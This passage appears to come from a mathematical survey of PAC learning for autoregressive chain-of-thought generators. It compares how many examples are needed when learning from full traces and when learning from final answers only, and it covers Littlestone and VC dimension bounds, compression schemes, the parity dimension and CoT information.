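1. Start with T₀ = 1. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, choose T_k at least four times as large as the previous point and so large that B(k, T_k) is less than T_k/2^(k+3). This is possible because B(k, T)/T tends to zero.
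2. Set r(T_k) = T_k/2^k for every k, including k = 0. Connect these values by straight lines and round up to whole numbers.

Before rounding, the ratio r(T)/T falls steadily from 1 at T₀ to 1/2 at T₁, 1/4 at T₂ and so on, so r is sublinear. The function r never decreases, because T grows at least fourfold from one point to the next while the ratio only halves. It is also subadditive, because the ratio at S + T is no higher than at S or at T, and multiplying it by S + T gives r(S + T) ≤ r(S) + r(T). Rounding up keeps r nondecreasing and subadditive.

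By the taxonomy theorem, some base class has d_T = r(T) for all T. Since r(T) grows sublinearly, the class's dimension must be some finite k. But at T = T_k, d_T is at least T_k/2^k, which is more than eight times the supposed upper bound B(k, T_k), so no such dimension can exist.

If we could always choose T_k = 4^k, the rate would equal √T at these points. With bounds closer to linear, we must place the points further apart, so the rate stays close to linear for longer. Lechner and Ben-David had used the same kind of diagonal argument for classes of distributions. Hanneke and colleagues note that it also works if T is replaced by a slower benchmark that grows without limit. So no dimension characterizes growth slower than √T or slower than ln T either.

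For each fixed T, d_T still determines how many final answers a learner needs. The theorem rules out only a single number, assigned to F independently of T, that gives a sublinear bound for all T. It does not rule out conditions that guarantee slow growth for some classes without covering all of them.

### Conditions for logarithmic growth

One such condition is a finite Littlestone dimension. The linear bound counted all strings that could follow a prompt, but a class may produce only a small fraction of them. We can count more carefully using a tree with the first prompt at the root and two branches at each node, one for each possible next token, down to depth T. Each path then continues into the same kind of tree for the second prompt, and so on until all m prompts are included. The combined tree has depth mT, and each generator follows a single path through it, which gives the generator's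 traces for all m prompts.

A version of the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma for trees limits the number of branches that generators in F follow. If F has Littlestone dimension L, there are at most

C(mT, 0) + C(mT, 1) + … + C(mT, L)

of them. Shattering m prompts requires at least 2^m. For L = 1, this means 2^m ≤ mT + 1, which allows at most 9 prompts for T = 100 and at most 17 for T = 10,000. In general, as Joshi and colleagues proved, d_T is at most of order L ln T.

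This bound does not limit the bit-sequence class because the class has infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can ask for the first bit of the sequence, declare the learner's prediction wrong, and repeat this for each later bit without end.

Finite Littlestone dimension is a stronger condition than the argument needs. The nodes of a mistake tree can be arbitrary strings, whereas generation from a prompt reaches only strings that begin with that prompt. Hanneke and colleagues therefore look for complete binary trees within the tree of all traces that F produces from a single prompt. These binary trees may skip generation steps, but all branchings at the same depth must occur at the same step. The *autoregressive tree dimension* of F is the greatest depth of such a tree over all prompts and all T, or infinity if the depth is unbounded. It is never greater than the Littlestone dimension.

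If this dimension is a finite number A, the class produces at most C(T, 0) + … + C(T, A) different traces of length T from any one prompt, instead of 2^T. Each trace involves T applications of the generator, so the number of strings it is applied to is polynomial in T. The rest of the argument follows the proof of the linear bound. The ordinary Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma limits how many ways F can label these strings, which requires the VC dimension d to be finite too, and comparing that limit with 2^m shows that d_T is at most of order A·d·ln T.

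For A = d = 1, each prompt has at most T + 1 traces and T(T + 1) relevant strings. The condition 2^m ≤ mT(T + 1) + 1 then limits the number of prompts, m, to 17 for T = 100 and 31 for T = 10,000. These bounds are somewhat weaker than those for a Littlestone dimension of 1, but they apply to more classes.

Hanneke and colleagues give an example in which both A and d are 1 although the Littlestone dimension is infinite. They number the nodes of an infinite binary tree level by level and let the string of i zeros stand for node i. Each generator corresponds to one infinite path through the tree. It outputs 1 on the string for any node where its path turns right, and 0 on every other string. An adversary who chooses the strings freely can walk down the tree and force a mistake at every node along the way. Generation from a single prompt doesn't allow this, because once a generator outputs a 1,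 the string is no longer all zeros and every later token is 0.

Neither condition is necessary for logarithmic growth. The class with the rate ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 1 in the table above has infinite autoregressive tree dimension because its sequences can branch at every position in the infinite set N. Its final answers are still easy to learn because the positions in N are so far apart that any T consecutive positions contain few of them.

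### Why some dependence on T remains

The logarithmic bound left open whether d_T must depend on T at all when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Joshi and colleagues knew that the factor L was necessary, because for every L they had a base class with VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimension L for which d_T = L whenever T exceeds L. But d_T stops growing with T in that example, so the factor ln T could have been an artefact of the proof.

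*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows with two constructions that this is not an artefact. One is a class with Littlestone dimension 1, the smallest possible for a class with more than one generator. Every generator in the class differs from a fixed baseline generator on exactly one string. A learner that predicts single tokens can follow the baseline until its first mistake, which reveals the exceptional string and therefore the true generator.

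Final answers reveal the same information much more slowly. Take T = 16 and three prompts, each consisting of sixteen 0s, a 1, and then one, two or three more 0s. There are eight variants, numbered 3 to 10. Variant k differs from the baseline only on the string of sixteen 0s, a 1 and k more 0s, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. Starting from any of the three prompts, variant k therefore appends 0s until it reaches that string, and then appends a second 1, whose position encodes k. After that, every variant follows the baseline, which appends 15 − k zeros and then the three binary digits of k − 3.

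Generation stops after sixteen steps. Each extra 0 in the prompt saves one step at the start, so the prompt with i extra 0s has just enough steps left for i binary digits, and its final answer is the i-th digit. To get the answers 1, 0, 1, we need k − 3 = 5, which is 101 in binary, and hence variant 8:

| Extra 0s in the prompt | Trace of variant 8 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000000 1 0000000 1 | 1 |
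| 2 | 000000 1 0000000 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 00000 1 0000000 101 | 1 |

The eight variants produce all eight combinations of answers, so the final-answer class shatters the three prompts. A larger T allows more positions for the second 1, and thus more digits. The full class contains variants of one baseline for all sufficiently large T, so its Littlestone dimension is still 1. For any monotone-subadditive rate r that is at most ¼ log₂ T for large T, Doron-Arad and colleagues use this construction to obtain a class whose d_T grows like r(T), up to a constant factor.

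The other construction shows that the bound of order L ln T is best possible, up to a constant factor, for arbitrarily large L. It uses T^(10n) random generators, where n controls the Littlestone dimension. On each relevant string, a generator outputs a prescribed majority token with probability 1 − 1/T and the other token with probability 1/T. Each time the true generator departs from the majority, only about one in T of the generators still possible remains so. After a number of departures proportional to n, none is left. This suggests that the Littlestone dimension is of order n, and a union bound over all possible mistake trees confirms that this holds with high probability.

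After T steps the odds are far more even. The relevant strings consist only of 0s, and the majority token is 0 unless the number of 0s is a multiple of T, in which case it is 1. From a prompt whose length is one more than a multiple of T, a generator that always outputs the majority token produces T − 1 zeros and then a 1. If it departs from the majority before the last step, it outputs a 1 too soon, after which the string is no longer relevant and all further tokens are 0. For T = 100, the final answer is therefore 1 with probability 0.99^100, about 37 percent, and 0 otherwise.

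Either final answer is therefore consistent with a constant fraction of the generators. Ruling them all out takes on the order of ln(T^(10n)), or 10n ln T, answers, and Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that the class shatters a set of prompts whose size is of order n ln T. This class depends on T, so they combine the classes for different T into one by padding their strings with very different numbers of leading 0s. A single output of 1 then identifies the generator's original class, and the combination raises the Littlestone dimension by at most 1.

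## Learning from complete traces when the VC dimension is finite

In the bit-sequence class, final answers become harder to learn in proportion to T, but learning from complete traces removes this dependence on T. As we saw for T = 4, a single trace from the prompt 0000 reveals the answers to all four shattered prompts.

A simple learner exploits this for every T and every distribution of prompts. It finds the 1 in the training traces that lies furthest along the stored sequence, at position p. The prompt and trace containing this 1 give the first p bits, and the learner assumes that all later bits are 0. Its trace for a new prompt is wrong only if the true trace contains a 1 beyond position p. Suppose we rank all prompts by the position of the last 1 in their traces, putting those without a 1 at the bottom. The learner errs only on prompts that rank above every training prompt. These have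 total probability above ε only if all m examples miss the top portion of the ranking, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Whatever T is, 90 traces are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. By contrast, with T = 10,000, a learner that sees 5,000 final answers has an expected error of at least 1/4 in the worst case.

### Counting labellings of prefixes

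For a general base class F of VC dimension d, Joshi and colleagues split each trace into T one-step examples. If the prompt x has the trace y₁y₂…y_T, the true generator labels x with y₁, the string xy₁ with y₂, the string xy₁y₂ with y₃, and so on. A generator reproduces the trace if and only if it fits all T examples. The learner turns its m traces into mT one-step examples and returns any generator in F that fits them all.

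Which of m given traces a generator reproduces depends only on its labels on mT strings. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, F can label those strings in at most (emT/d)^d ways. For final answers, the number of strings was about m·2^T because every possible continuation of each prompt had to be counted, whereas a trace fixes one continuation. The logarithm of the bound on the number of labellings therefore grows with T like d ln T instead of dT.

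The ghost-sample argument now goes through with whole traces in place of labels. A consistent learner fails with probability at most

2 · (2emT/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

For d = 3 and the usual tolerances, this bound guarantees success with 1,697 examples when T = 1 (the same number as for the half-planes), 2,565 traces when T = 100, and 3,412 when T = 10,000. Joshi and colleagues state the general bound as order (d ln T ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Because the argument bounds the error on whole traces, it covers full-trace learning as well as trace-supervised learning.

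Some consistent learners need the factor ln T. Li shows this with prompts that are lists of inputs, where the trace gives the inputs' labels in order. Take the eight inputs 000, 001, …, 111 and the rules that label at most one of them 1. The true rule labels everything 0. There are three possible prompts, and prompt r lists the four inputs whose r-th digit is 1. Once the learner has seen prompts 1 and 2 with all their labels, only 000 or 001 could still have label 1. Three rules remain, which are the true rule, the rule that labels only 000 with 1, and the rule that labels only 001 with 1. The last of these gets prompt 3 wrong, so a learner that picks a consistent rule at random errs on prompt 3 with probability 1/3.

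With longer lists, the number of different prompts rises to about log₂ T. Such a learner still errs on each unseen prompt with probability at least 1/3, so it has to see most of them. Li combines d copies of the construction to show that the random choice can require on the order of d ln T/ε traces. A learner that prefers the rule with the fewest 1s would have no difficulty here, so the logarithm comes from breaking ties at random.

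### Compressing a sample of traces

Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on T by choosing a learner based on a *sample compression scheme*, which keeps a few training examples, possibly with some bits of side information, and uses them to rebuild a predictor that fits the whole sample. The rectangle learner for medium build has such a scheme. The outermost positive examples on the four sides determine the smallest rectangle, so keeping four men is enough, however many were in the sample.

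Compression leads to learning because only a few predictors are possible. One can choose k examples out of m in at most m^k ways, and each choice gives one predictor. If that predictor has error above ε, it fits the other m − k examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). Without side information, the scheme therefore returns a bad predictor with probability at most

m^k · (1 − ε)^(m−k).

This expression does not depend on the number of possible labels, so a label can be a trace of any length. The bit-sequence learner keeps one trace, for which the expression gives a sufficient sample size of 194 traces, compared with 90 from the direct argument. The remaining step is to compress samples from an arbitrary base class to a number of traces that does not grow with T.

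Hanneke and colleagues adapt a scheme that Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff designed for ordinary yes/no rules. They begin with the *inflated sample*, which contains all mT one-step examples. Because F has finite VC dimension, uniform convergence guarantees that for any weights on these examples that add up to 1, there is a small set of s examples, with s of order d, that has the following property. Every generator in F that fits the set is correct on examples with at least 2/3 of the total weight. Such a generator is a *weak rule*, correct more often than not but possibly far from perfect.

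The s examples come from at most s traces, and we can fit the generator to every step of those traces instead of only the selected steps. The generator then also fits the selected steps, so it is still correct on 2/3 of the weight. To recover this weak rule later, we only need to keep at most s whole traces and rerun the same fitting procedure. If we kept the selected steps instead, we would need log₂ T bits for each one to record its position in its trace, which would bring back the dependence on T.

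So far, each weighting of the examples has its own weak rule, but we need a single combination of rules that works for all examples. We can set this up as a game in which one player picks a one-step example, the other picks a weak rule, and the second player wins if the rule labels the example correctly. If the first player chooses at random with known probabilities, the argument above shows that the second player can win with probability at least 2/3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that the second player can choose a weak rule at random, with fixed probabilities, and win with probability at least 2/3 against every example. If we use those probabilities as weights, at least 2/3 of the rules, by weight, are correct on any given one-step example.

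This mixture may contain a huge number of rules, so we draw n of them at random and take a majority vote. To bound n, Hanneke and colleagues apply uniform convergence a second time, with the roles of rules and inputs exchanged. This requires n to be of order d*, the dual VC dimension of F. A union bound over all mT examples would instead require n to be of order ln(mT), which would bring back the dependence on T. With n of order d*, the share of correct votes on every example is within 1/8 of its share in the mixture. Since 2/3 − 1/8 exceeds 1/2, the majority is correct on all mT examples.

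The majority vote is a next-token rule, though it may lie outside F. On a training prompt, it outputs the correct first token. The prompt followed by that token is also in the inflated sample, so the vote gets the next token right too, and so on through the whole trace. To rebuild the vote, we keep n sets of at most s traces each, along with side information that assigns the traces to the sets. The total size of the scheme is of order d·d*, up to logarithms of d and d*. For every T, learning is therefore guaranteed with a number of traces of order (d·d* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to the same logarithms.

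### The dual VC dimension and how to avoid it

The *dual VC dimension* is the largest number n for which there are n rules such that, for every subset of them, some input gets the label 1 from the rules in the subset and 0 from the others. For thresholds on a line it is 1, because no point gets the label 1 from the lower of two thresholds and 0 from the higher.

Patrick Assouad proved that d* is at most 2^(d+1), and it can be exponentially larger than d. Suppose a class has 1,024 rules and, for each subset of them, there is one input that only the rules in that subset label 1. The dual VC dimension is then 1,024. The VC dimension is only 10, because 1,024 rules can produce at most 2¹⁰ labellings. The rules do shatter ten inputs, which can be found by numbering the rules in binary and using one input for each digit. For this base class, d·d* is 10,240, but by the bound for finite classes,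 231 examples are enough for the usual tolerances, whatever T is. This suggests that the dependence on d* comes more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of learning. For many natural classes, including linear classifiers, d* is of the same order as d.

Hanneke and colleagues show that some base classes allow a simpler compression without the factor d*. A compression scheme is *stable* if deleting examples it does not keep never changes which examples it keeps. For instance, the line that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin depends only on a few of the points closest to it, so removing other points does not move the line.

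Suppose F has a stable scheme that keeps at most k one-step examples and uses no side information. Given a sample of traces, we inflate it into one-step examples, run the scheme, and keep every trace that contains a selected step, which leaves at most k traces. To rebuild the predictor, we inflate the kept traces and run the scheme again. The new inflated sample lacks only steps that the scheme did not select the first time, so by stability it selects the same steps as before. The reconstruction needs neither a majority vote nor a record of which steps were selected.

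Stable schemes also have a better guarantee than ordinary ones. Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and Nikita Zhivotovskiy proved in 2020 that the factor ln(1/ε) can be dropped for them, so (k + ln(1/δ))/ε traces are enough, up to a constant factor. In the bit-sequence class, keeping only the longest string with label 1 gives a stable scheme with k = 1. Every class of finite Littlestone dimension L has a stable scheme with k = L. For other classes of VC dimension d, Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε always holds.

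### The optimal rate

In July 2026, Li proved that it does. The proof treats each trace as a single label and uses the *one-inclusion* method, in which the learner gets n prompts and the traces for all but one of them, then predicts the missing trace.

Given n prompts, each generator in F produces a combination of n traces. If one prompt's trace is hidden, the combinations that match the revealed traces differ only at that prompt, and the learner must pick one. Suppose it can fix its picks in advance so that, whichever combination is correct, it makes a mistake for at most K of the n choices of hidden prompt. If this works for every n, a 2023 theorem of Aden-Ali and colleagues converts it into a PAC learner that needs on the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, without adding a factor of ln(1/ε).

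For ordinary multiclass learning, K can be the DS dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class produces a pseudo-cube. Generation can raise the DS dimension of a class. With help from ChatGPT, Li found a finite base class whose DS dimension is 2 for single tokens and at least 3 for traces. This rules out proving that generation never raises the DS dimension, which would have been enough.

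Li avoids this problem with a stricter kind of pseudo-cube. In an ordinary pseudo-cube, every string has, for each position, at least one neighbour that differs from it only there. In an *even pseudo-cube*, whenever we fix the entries at all positions but one, the number of strings in the set with those entries is even, possibly zero. The *parity dimension* is the largest number of inputs on which a class produces a nonempty even pseudo-cube. The 2^n labellings of a shattered set of n inputs form an even pseudo-cube, because exactly two of them remain whenever we fix all labels but one. The six strings ap, bp, bq, cq, cr and ar from the earlier example also form one. The parity dimension never exceeds the DS dimension, since an even group that contains one string must contain another. For yes/no rules, both equal the VC dimension.

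The advantage of even numbers is that their sums are even. Suppose the generators in F produce an even pseudo-cube of traces on n prompts. We now look for n strings on which their single next tokens form an even pseudo-cube:

1. Start with the first prompt and all its traces together. For every choice of the other n − 1 traces, the number of combinations is even.
2. Split the combinations by the next token of the first prompt's trace. If every part still contains an even number of combinations for every choice of the other traces, continue into a part that is not empty and split it again.
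3. Stop as soon as some part contains an odd number for some choice of the other traces. This must happen before the end of the trace, because one complete trace and one choice of the others determine a single combination, and one is odd.
4. At the stopping point, record only which next tokens have odd counts. For each choice of the other traces there is an even number of such tokens, because the total count is even.
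5. Repeat this for the remaining prompts. The earlier groupings only add even numbers together, so all the counts stay even.

For example, with a single prompt and the traces 00 and 01, both traces begin with 0, so that part contains two combinations and we continue. After the initial 0, the next token can be 0 or 1, each with a count of one, so we stop. In general, we extend every prompt by the beginning of one of its traces, and F produces an even pseudo-cube of next tokens on the resulting n strings. The parity dimension of the trace class is therefore at most that of F. The same argument fails for ordinary pseudo-cubes because two neighbouring traces may differ only near the end. Their shorter beginnings then coincide, which leaves a string without a neighbour.

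The other half of the proof shows that K can be the parity dimension. If a class has parity dimension k, every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each possible combination is a sum, modulo 2, of functions that each depend on at most k of the n positions. Li counts how many of these functions depend on each position, and this count bounds how often the picks in the one-inclusion method must conflict.

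For binary tokens, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε traces are enough for full-trace learning, and hence for trace-supervised learning. The bound does not contain T, d*, or a logarithm of 1/ε. It also applies when generation stops at a special token instead of after T steps. With more than two tokens, even infinitely many, the DS dimension of F replaces d. The majority-vote construction, by contrast, does not seem to extend to unlimited sets of tokens.

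| Learner | Number of traces that is enough, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Any consistent generator | (d ln T ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Majority vote of weak rules | (d·d* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to logarithms of d and d* |
| Stable scheme that keeps k examples | (k + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| One-inclusion predictor | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε |

No bound that holds for every base class can grow more slowly with d, whatever T is. A base class can include generators that assign an arbitrary bit to each of d prompts and then repeat that bit until the end. Their traces contain no more information than their final answers, so the coin-flip argument applies and a learner needs on the order of d/ε traces.

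This answers Hanneke and colleagues' question when the true generator belongs to F and the traces contain no errors. The learner that achieves the bound is less natural than the others in the table because it predicts whole traces, and there may be no single next-token rule that generates them. A majority vote provides such a rule. Li asks whether a learner that returns a next-token rule can also reach the optimal rate.

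### How much one trace is worth

The optimal rate is for the worst-case base class and distribution, and in other cases a trace can help far more. Suppose each generator stores d bits, one for each of d prompts, and every trace lists all d bits before ending with the bit for the given prompt. A single trace then reveals every answer, while a learner that sees only final answers needs on the order of d/ε examples.

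Altabaa and colleagues introduced *CoT information* to measure this advantage. They fix a distribution of prompts and a true generator. For any other generator f in the class, let p(f) be the probability that f produces the correct trace, including the final answer, for a random prompt. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of −ln p(f) among generators whose final answers are wrong with probability above ε. It is large if every such generator produces wrong traces for most prompts.

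For example, suppose a generator gives the wrong final answer for 1 percent of prompts but the wrong trace for half of them. To detect with 99 percent confidence that it is not the true generator, we need 459 final answers but only 7 traces.

In a finite class, a generator with error above ε survives m training traces with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). By the union bound, a learner that returns any generator consistent with the traces needs at most

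(ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/I(ε)

examples, where the bound for final answers has ε in place of I(ε). The ratio I(ε)/ε therefore indicates roughly how many final answers one trace is worth. It is never below 1, because a wrong final answer always makes the trace wrong. If the intermediate tokens are unrelated to the answer, the ratio stays close to 1 for small ε. If any single trace identifies the generator, as in the example with d stored bits, I(ε) is infinite. For infinite classes, Altabaa and colleagues replace ln|F| with the VC dimension of the patterns of right and wrong traces, which is of order d ln T by the counting argument of Joshi and colleagues, and the bound gains a logarithmic factor.

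They also prove lower bounds. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) traces, there is a probability of at least δ that some generator with error at least ε fits the whole sample. So the dependence on I(ε) is unavoidable, but this bound does not grow with the size of the class. Another lower bound, which allows for noise in the traces, increases with the logarithm of the number of generators whose final answers all differ from one another by at least ε. But it divides by an average of the CoT information over pairs of generators, whereas I(ε) is a minimum. The average can be much larger, so the upper and lower bounds do not always match.

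Unlike the VC dimension, the CoT information I(ε) depends on the distribution and the true generator, so a learner that knows only F cannot use it to choose a sample size in advance. In the worst case, as with the generators that repeat a single bit, I(ε) is hardly larger than ε.

Simulations suggest that the measure predicts the advantage fairly well. Altabaa and colleagues used classes small enough to compute I(ε) exactly. One class consists of generators that compute each new bit from a weighted sum of the last eight bits, with weights −1, 0 or 1, for T = 16 steps. For the smallest errors, I(ε)/ε was about 6, and learning from traces took about five times fewer examples than learning from final answers. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether a string belongs to a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The trace was the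 sequence of states that the machine passes through. Here the ratio was about 600, and the observed gain was between 100 and 1,000. The larger advantage is plausible because each step of the trace shows one of the machine's transitions between states, while the final answer is a single yes or no.

These advantages all assume that some generator in the class produces the training traces. Altabaa and colleagues give an example in which traces make learning harder. Suppose some generator in the class gets every final answer right, but none reproduces any training trace, perhaps because people wrote the solutions in a style that no generator in the class can produce. A learner that minimises the number of wrong traces then has no basis for choosing a generator, because every generator gets all the traces wrong. If the learner ignored the intermediate tokens and fitted only the final answers,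 the ordinary PAC guarantee would apply.

Between these extremes, the guarantee depends on how closely errors on traces track errors on answers. Altabaa and colleagues define a generator's excess error, on traces or on answers, as its error minus the lowest such error in the class. Their agnostic version of CoT information is the smallest excess error on traces among generators whose excess error on answers is at least ε. The number of traces that is enough to guarantee learning grows with the inverse square of this quantity. The result gives no guarantee in the example, where the quantity is zero.

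## Traces when the base class has infinite VC dimension

The bounds on learning from traces that depend on the VC dimension d of the base class give no guarantee when d is infinite. Such classes are plausible because, as Hanneke and colleagues point out, the next token may be hard to predict while the answer at the end of a longer computation is easy. If there are finitely many possible tokens, infinite VC dimension rules out full-trace learning for every T, but it does not determine whether the two tasks that test only the final answer are learnable.

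### Whole traces cannot be learned

A full-trace learner has to get the first token right, and the first token is the generator's value on the prompt. This alone doesn't prove that full-trace learning is at least as hard as learning the base class F, because a learner for F sees only first tokens during training, while a full-trace learner also sees the T − 1 tokens after them. Those extra tokens might contain information about the first tokens of other prompts.

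Hanneke and colleagues close this gap by counting. Suppose full-trace learning is possible for some T. With binary tokens, each trace is one of 2^T labels, so the trace class must have a finite Natarajan dimension N. By the bound for classes with finitely many labels, generators in F then produce at most m^N · 2^(2TN) different combinations of traces on m prompts. Generators with different first tokens on some prompt also have different traces there, so F labels the m prompts in at most that many ways. If F shatters them, we get

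2^m ≤ m^N · 2^(2TN), or equivalently m ≤ N(2T + log₂ m).

For N = 1 and T = 10, this allows at most 24 prompts. In general, m is at most of order NT, so F has finite VC dimension. Conversely, finite VC dimension is enough for full-trace learning at every T. Full-trace learning over a finite alphabet is therefore either possible for all T or impossible for all T, and the VC dimension of F decides which. (With more than two tokens, the Natarajan dimension of F takes its place.)

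The factor T in this bound is necessary. Suppose each generator stores a list of T − 1 bits, one for each of T − 1 prompts, and its trace for a prompt is that prompt's bit followed by the full list. F shatters the prompts, so its VC dimension is at least T − 1. But a single trace identifies the generator, so no two of these prompts can be N-shattered. The extra tokens can thus reveal the first tokens of about T other prompts, which is too few to cover the sets when F shatters arbitrarily large ones.

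### Final answers may still be learnable

With infinite VC dimension, no learner can reliably reproduce whole traces, but a trace-supervised learner only has to get the final answers right, and traces it cannot reproduce may still help. An example combines two earlier classes. On strings that begin with 1, the generator drops the 1 and follows the bit-sequence rule, with its stored infinite sequence. On strings that begin with 0, it gives arbitrary labels to 01, 001, 0001 and so on, and outputs 0 everywhere else. The arbitrary labels make the VC dimension infinite, so full-trace learning is impossible. For T ≥ 2, however, the final answer to any prompt that begins with 0 is 0. A trace-supervised learner can answer 0 on those prompts and use the bit-sequence learner on the others. The number of traces it needs therefore does not depend on T, whereas a learner that sees only final answers needs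 a number of them that grows in proportion to T.

In other classes of infinite VC dimension, the traces are no help at all. Hanneke and colleagues construct one in which learnability alternates with T. Each generator stores an infinite sequence of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. On the string 0ᵏ1, meaning k zeros followed by a 1, it outputs bₖ. From then on it alternates between 0 and a copy of bₖ, which it can read off the string because bₖ is the token right after the first 1:

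| T | Trace for the prompt 0ᵏ1 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bₖ | bₖ |
| 2 | bₖ 0 | 0 |
| 3 | bₖ 0 bₖ | bₖ |
| 4 | bₖ 0 bₖ 0 | 0 |

All generators give the same output on every other string. Every generator appends 0 to a string of zeros, so no other prompt can become a string of the form 0ᵏ1. The generators therefore differ only in their answers to the prompts 0ᵏ1.

For even T, these answers are all 0, so the final-answer class contains a single function and a learner needs no examples. For odd T, the answer is bₖ, and the trace for 0ᵏ1 contains no stored bit except bₖ, so complete traces help no more than final answers. By the coin-flip argument, no number of examples is then enough. Each additional generation step therefore switches the problem between needing no examples and being unlearnable.

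Alternation is one of many possible patterns. The following variant, derived by extending the published construction, produces all of them. Let r be any function that assigns to each T ≥ 2 a non-negative integer or infinity. The generator again outputs bₖ on 0ᵏ1. On 0ᵏ1 followed by s ≥ 1 further tokens, it repeats the first of those tokens if k ≤ r(s + 1) and outputs 0 otherwise. On all other strings it outputs 0. After T steps, the final answer to 0ᵏ1 is bₖ for k up to r(T) and 0 for larger k. The final-answer class therefore has VC dimension d_T = r(T) for every T ≥ 2.

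When the base class has finite VC dimension, d_T grows at most linearly in T, and the number of traces a learner needs has a bound that does not depend on T. Neither bound holds here. With r(T) = 2^T and T = 20, the final-answer class shatters 1,048,576 prompts. Each trace reveals only the bit for its own prompt, so a learner needs at least half that many traces to guarantee a small error. The number of traces needed grows faster when r does, and r can grow arbitrarily fast.

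### How much a trace can add

In the even/odd class, traces make no difference to learnability. More generally, for a fixed T and a finite alphabet, if a class of infinite VC dimension can't be learned from final answers alone, traces don't make it learnable. The argument below is a derivation rather than a published theorem, though a published theorem about random generators leads to the same conclusion.

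A trace of T binary tokens contains at most T bits of information. Suppose the final-answer class shatters n prompts, and the training prompts are drawn uniformly from these n. For each of the 2^n labellings, we can pick one generator whose final answers match it. Once the m prompts in any learner's sample and its random choices are fixed, its output can depend only on the m traces. These contain at most mT bits in total, so the learner can return at most 2^(mT) different rules.

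The learner succeeds on a labelling if it returns a rule that is wrong on at most a quarter of the n prompts. A given rule is that close to only

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, ⌊n/4⌋) ≤ 2^(0.812n)

labellings. All the rules together therefore cover at most 2^(mT + 0.812n) of the 2^n labellings. If mT is well below 0.188n, the learner fails on nearly all of them. This is true for every draw of the prompts, so averaging over the draws gives some labelling on which the learner nearly always fails. The generator that we picked for this labelling defeats it.

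Suppose the class shatters 10,000 prompts and T = 10. A learner with 188 traces sees at most 1,880 bits, so it can return a rule with error at most 1/4 for fewer than 1% of the labellings of those prompts.

Conversely, if m traces guarantee an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 2/3, then

d_T ≤ 5.3mT + 4.

So trace-supervised learning is possible for a given T only if d_T is finite. If d_T is finite, final answers are enough for learning, so a learner given full traces can ignore the earlier steps. For each fixed T, the same base classes are therefore learnable from traces as from final answers, whether or not F has finite VC dimension. With k possible tokens instead of two, a trace contains at most T log₂ k bits, and the same argument works with the Natarajan dimension of the final-answer class.

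Applying the count to first tokens instead of last ones gives another proof that full-trace learning is impossible. If F shatters n prompts, a learner needs mT to be at least about 0.188n to predict their first tokens, and n can be arbitrarily large.

### The size of the saving

The inequality for d_T also limits how many examples traces can save. At error 1/4, learning from final answers takes at most on the order of T times as many examples as learning from traces. For a smaller error ε, we can again put most of the probability, 1 − 4ε, on one prompt and spread the remaining 4ε evenly over the other shattered prompts, which are then rare. A rule with error at most ε is wrong on at most a quarter of the rare prompts. Of m training examples, only about 4εm fall on rare prompts, and the rest all show the same trace. The learner therefore sees about T(1 + 4εm) bits, which by the same counting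 argument must be at least of order d_T.

Final-answer learning takes on the order of d_T/ε examples at fixed confidence. If m traces are enough for error ε, the number of final answers needed is therefore at most of order

T(m + 1/ε).

When m is at least of order 1/ε, as it usually is, traces reduce the number of examples needed by at most a factor of order T. The bit-sequence class reaches this limit, because learning it takes on the order of 1/ε examples with traces and T/ε with only final answers.

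The extra 1/ε matters when very few traces are enough. For example, in the earlier class whose traces list all d stored bits before the answer, T is d + 1. If only the d prompts with stored bits can occur, one trace replaces on the order of T/ε final answers, which saves more than a factor of T.

The closest published result is a theorem of Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, where the generator draws each token at random. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities of the last token. If m traces are enough for error ε/24 with probability at least 2/3, then at most

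(40T/ε)(1 + m)

final answers are enough for error ε with the same probability. Deterministic generators are the special case in which all probabilities are 0 or 1. In that case, small divergence and a small rate of wrong answers amount to the same thing, apart from the exact values of ε. The theorem therefore also implies that traces cannot make an unlearnable final-answer class learnable when tokens are binary and T is fixed.

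Their proof goes in the opposite direction from the counting argument. Instead of showing that a learner with few traces must fail, Doron-Arad and colleagues turn any learner that uses traces into one that doesn't:

1. Take m prompts without their traces.
2. Run the trace-supervised learner on every possible way of filling in the mT missing bits, with the same random choices each time. This gives a list of 2^(mT) rules.
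3. Use fresh prompts with final answers to choose or combine rules from the list.

One way of filling in the bits is correct, so the list contains the rule the learner would have returned from the real traces. That rule is good with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the procedure on three independent groups of prompts makes it very likely that the combined list contains at least one good rule. The list is finite and the logarithm of its length is of order mT, so finding a good predictor takes on the order of mT/ε final answers.

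For deterministic generators, the counting argument improves the Tm/ε in the bound to T(m + 1/ε). When tokens are random, Doron-Arad and colleagues show with a matching example that the factor T/ε is sometimes unavoidable. Neither argument bounds computing time, and with 100 traces of length 10, the list contains 2^1000 rules.

### Infinitely many tokens or unlimited traces

The counting argument requires a limit on how much information one trace can contain. If there are infinitely many possible tokens, a single token can encode an entire generator. The following example, constructed for this report, uses the natural numbers as tokens and T = 2.

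Each generator stores a finite set A of natural numbers. The code of A is c(A), the sum of 2^i over all i in A, so different sets have different codes. On a string of odd length, the generator outputs c(A). On a nonempty string of even length, it outputs 1 if the first token of the string belongs to A and 0 otherwise. On the empty string it outputs 0. For A = {1, 3}, the code is 2 + 8 = 10:

| Prompt | Trace | Final answer |
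|---|---|---|
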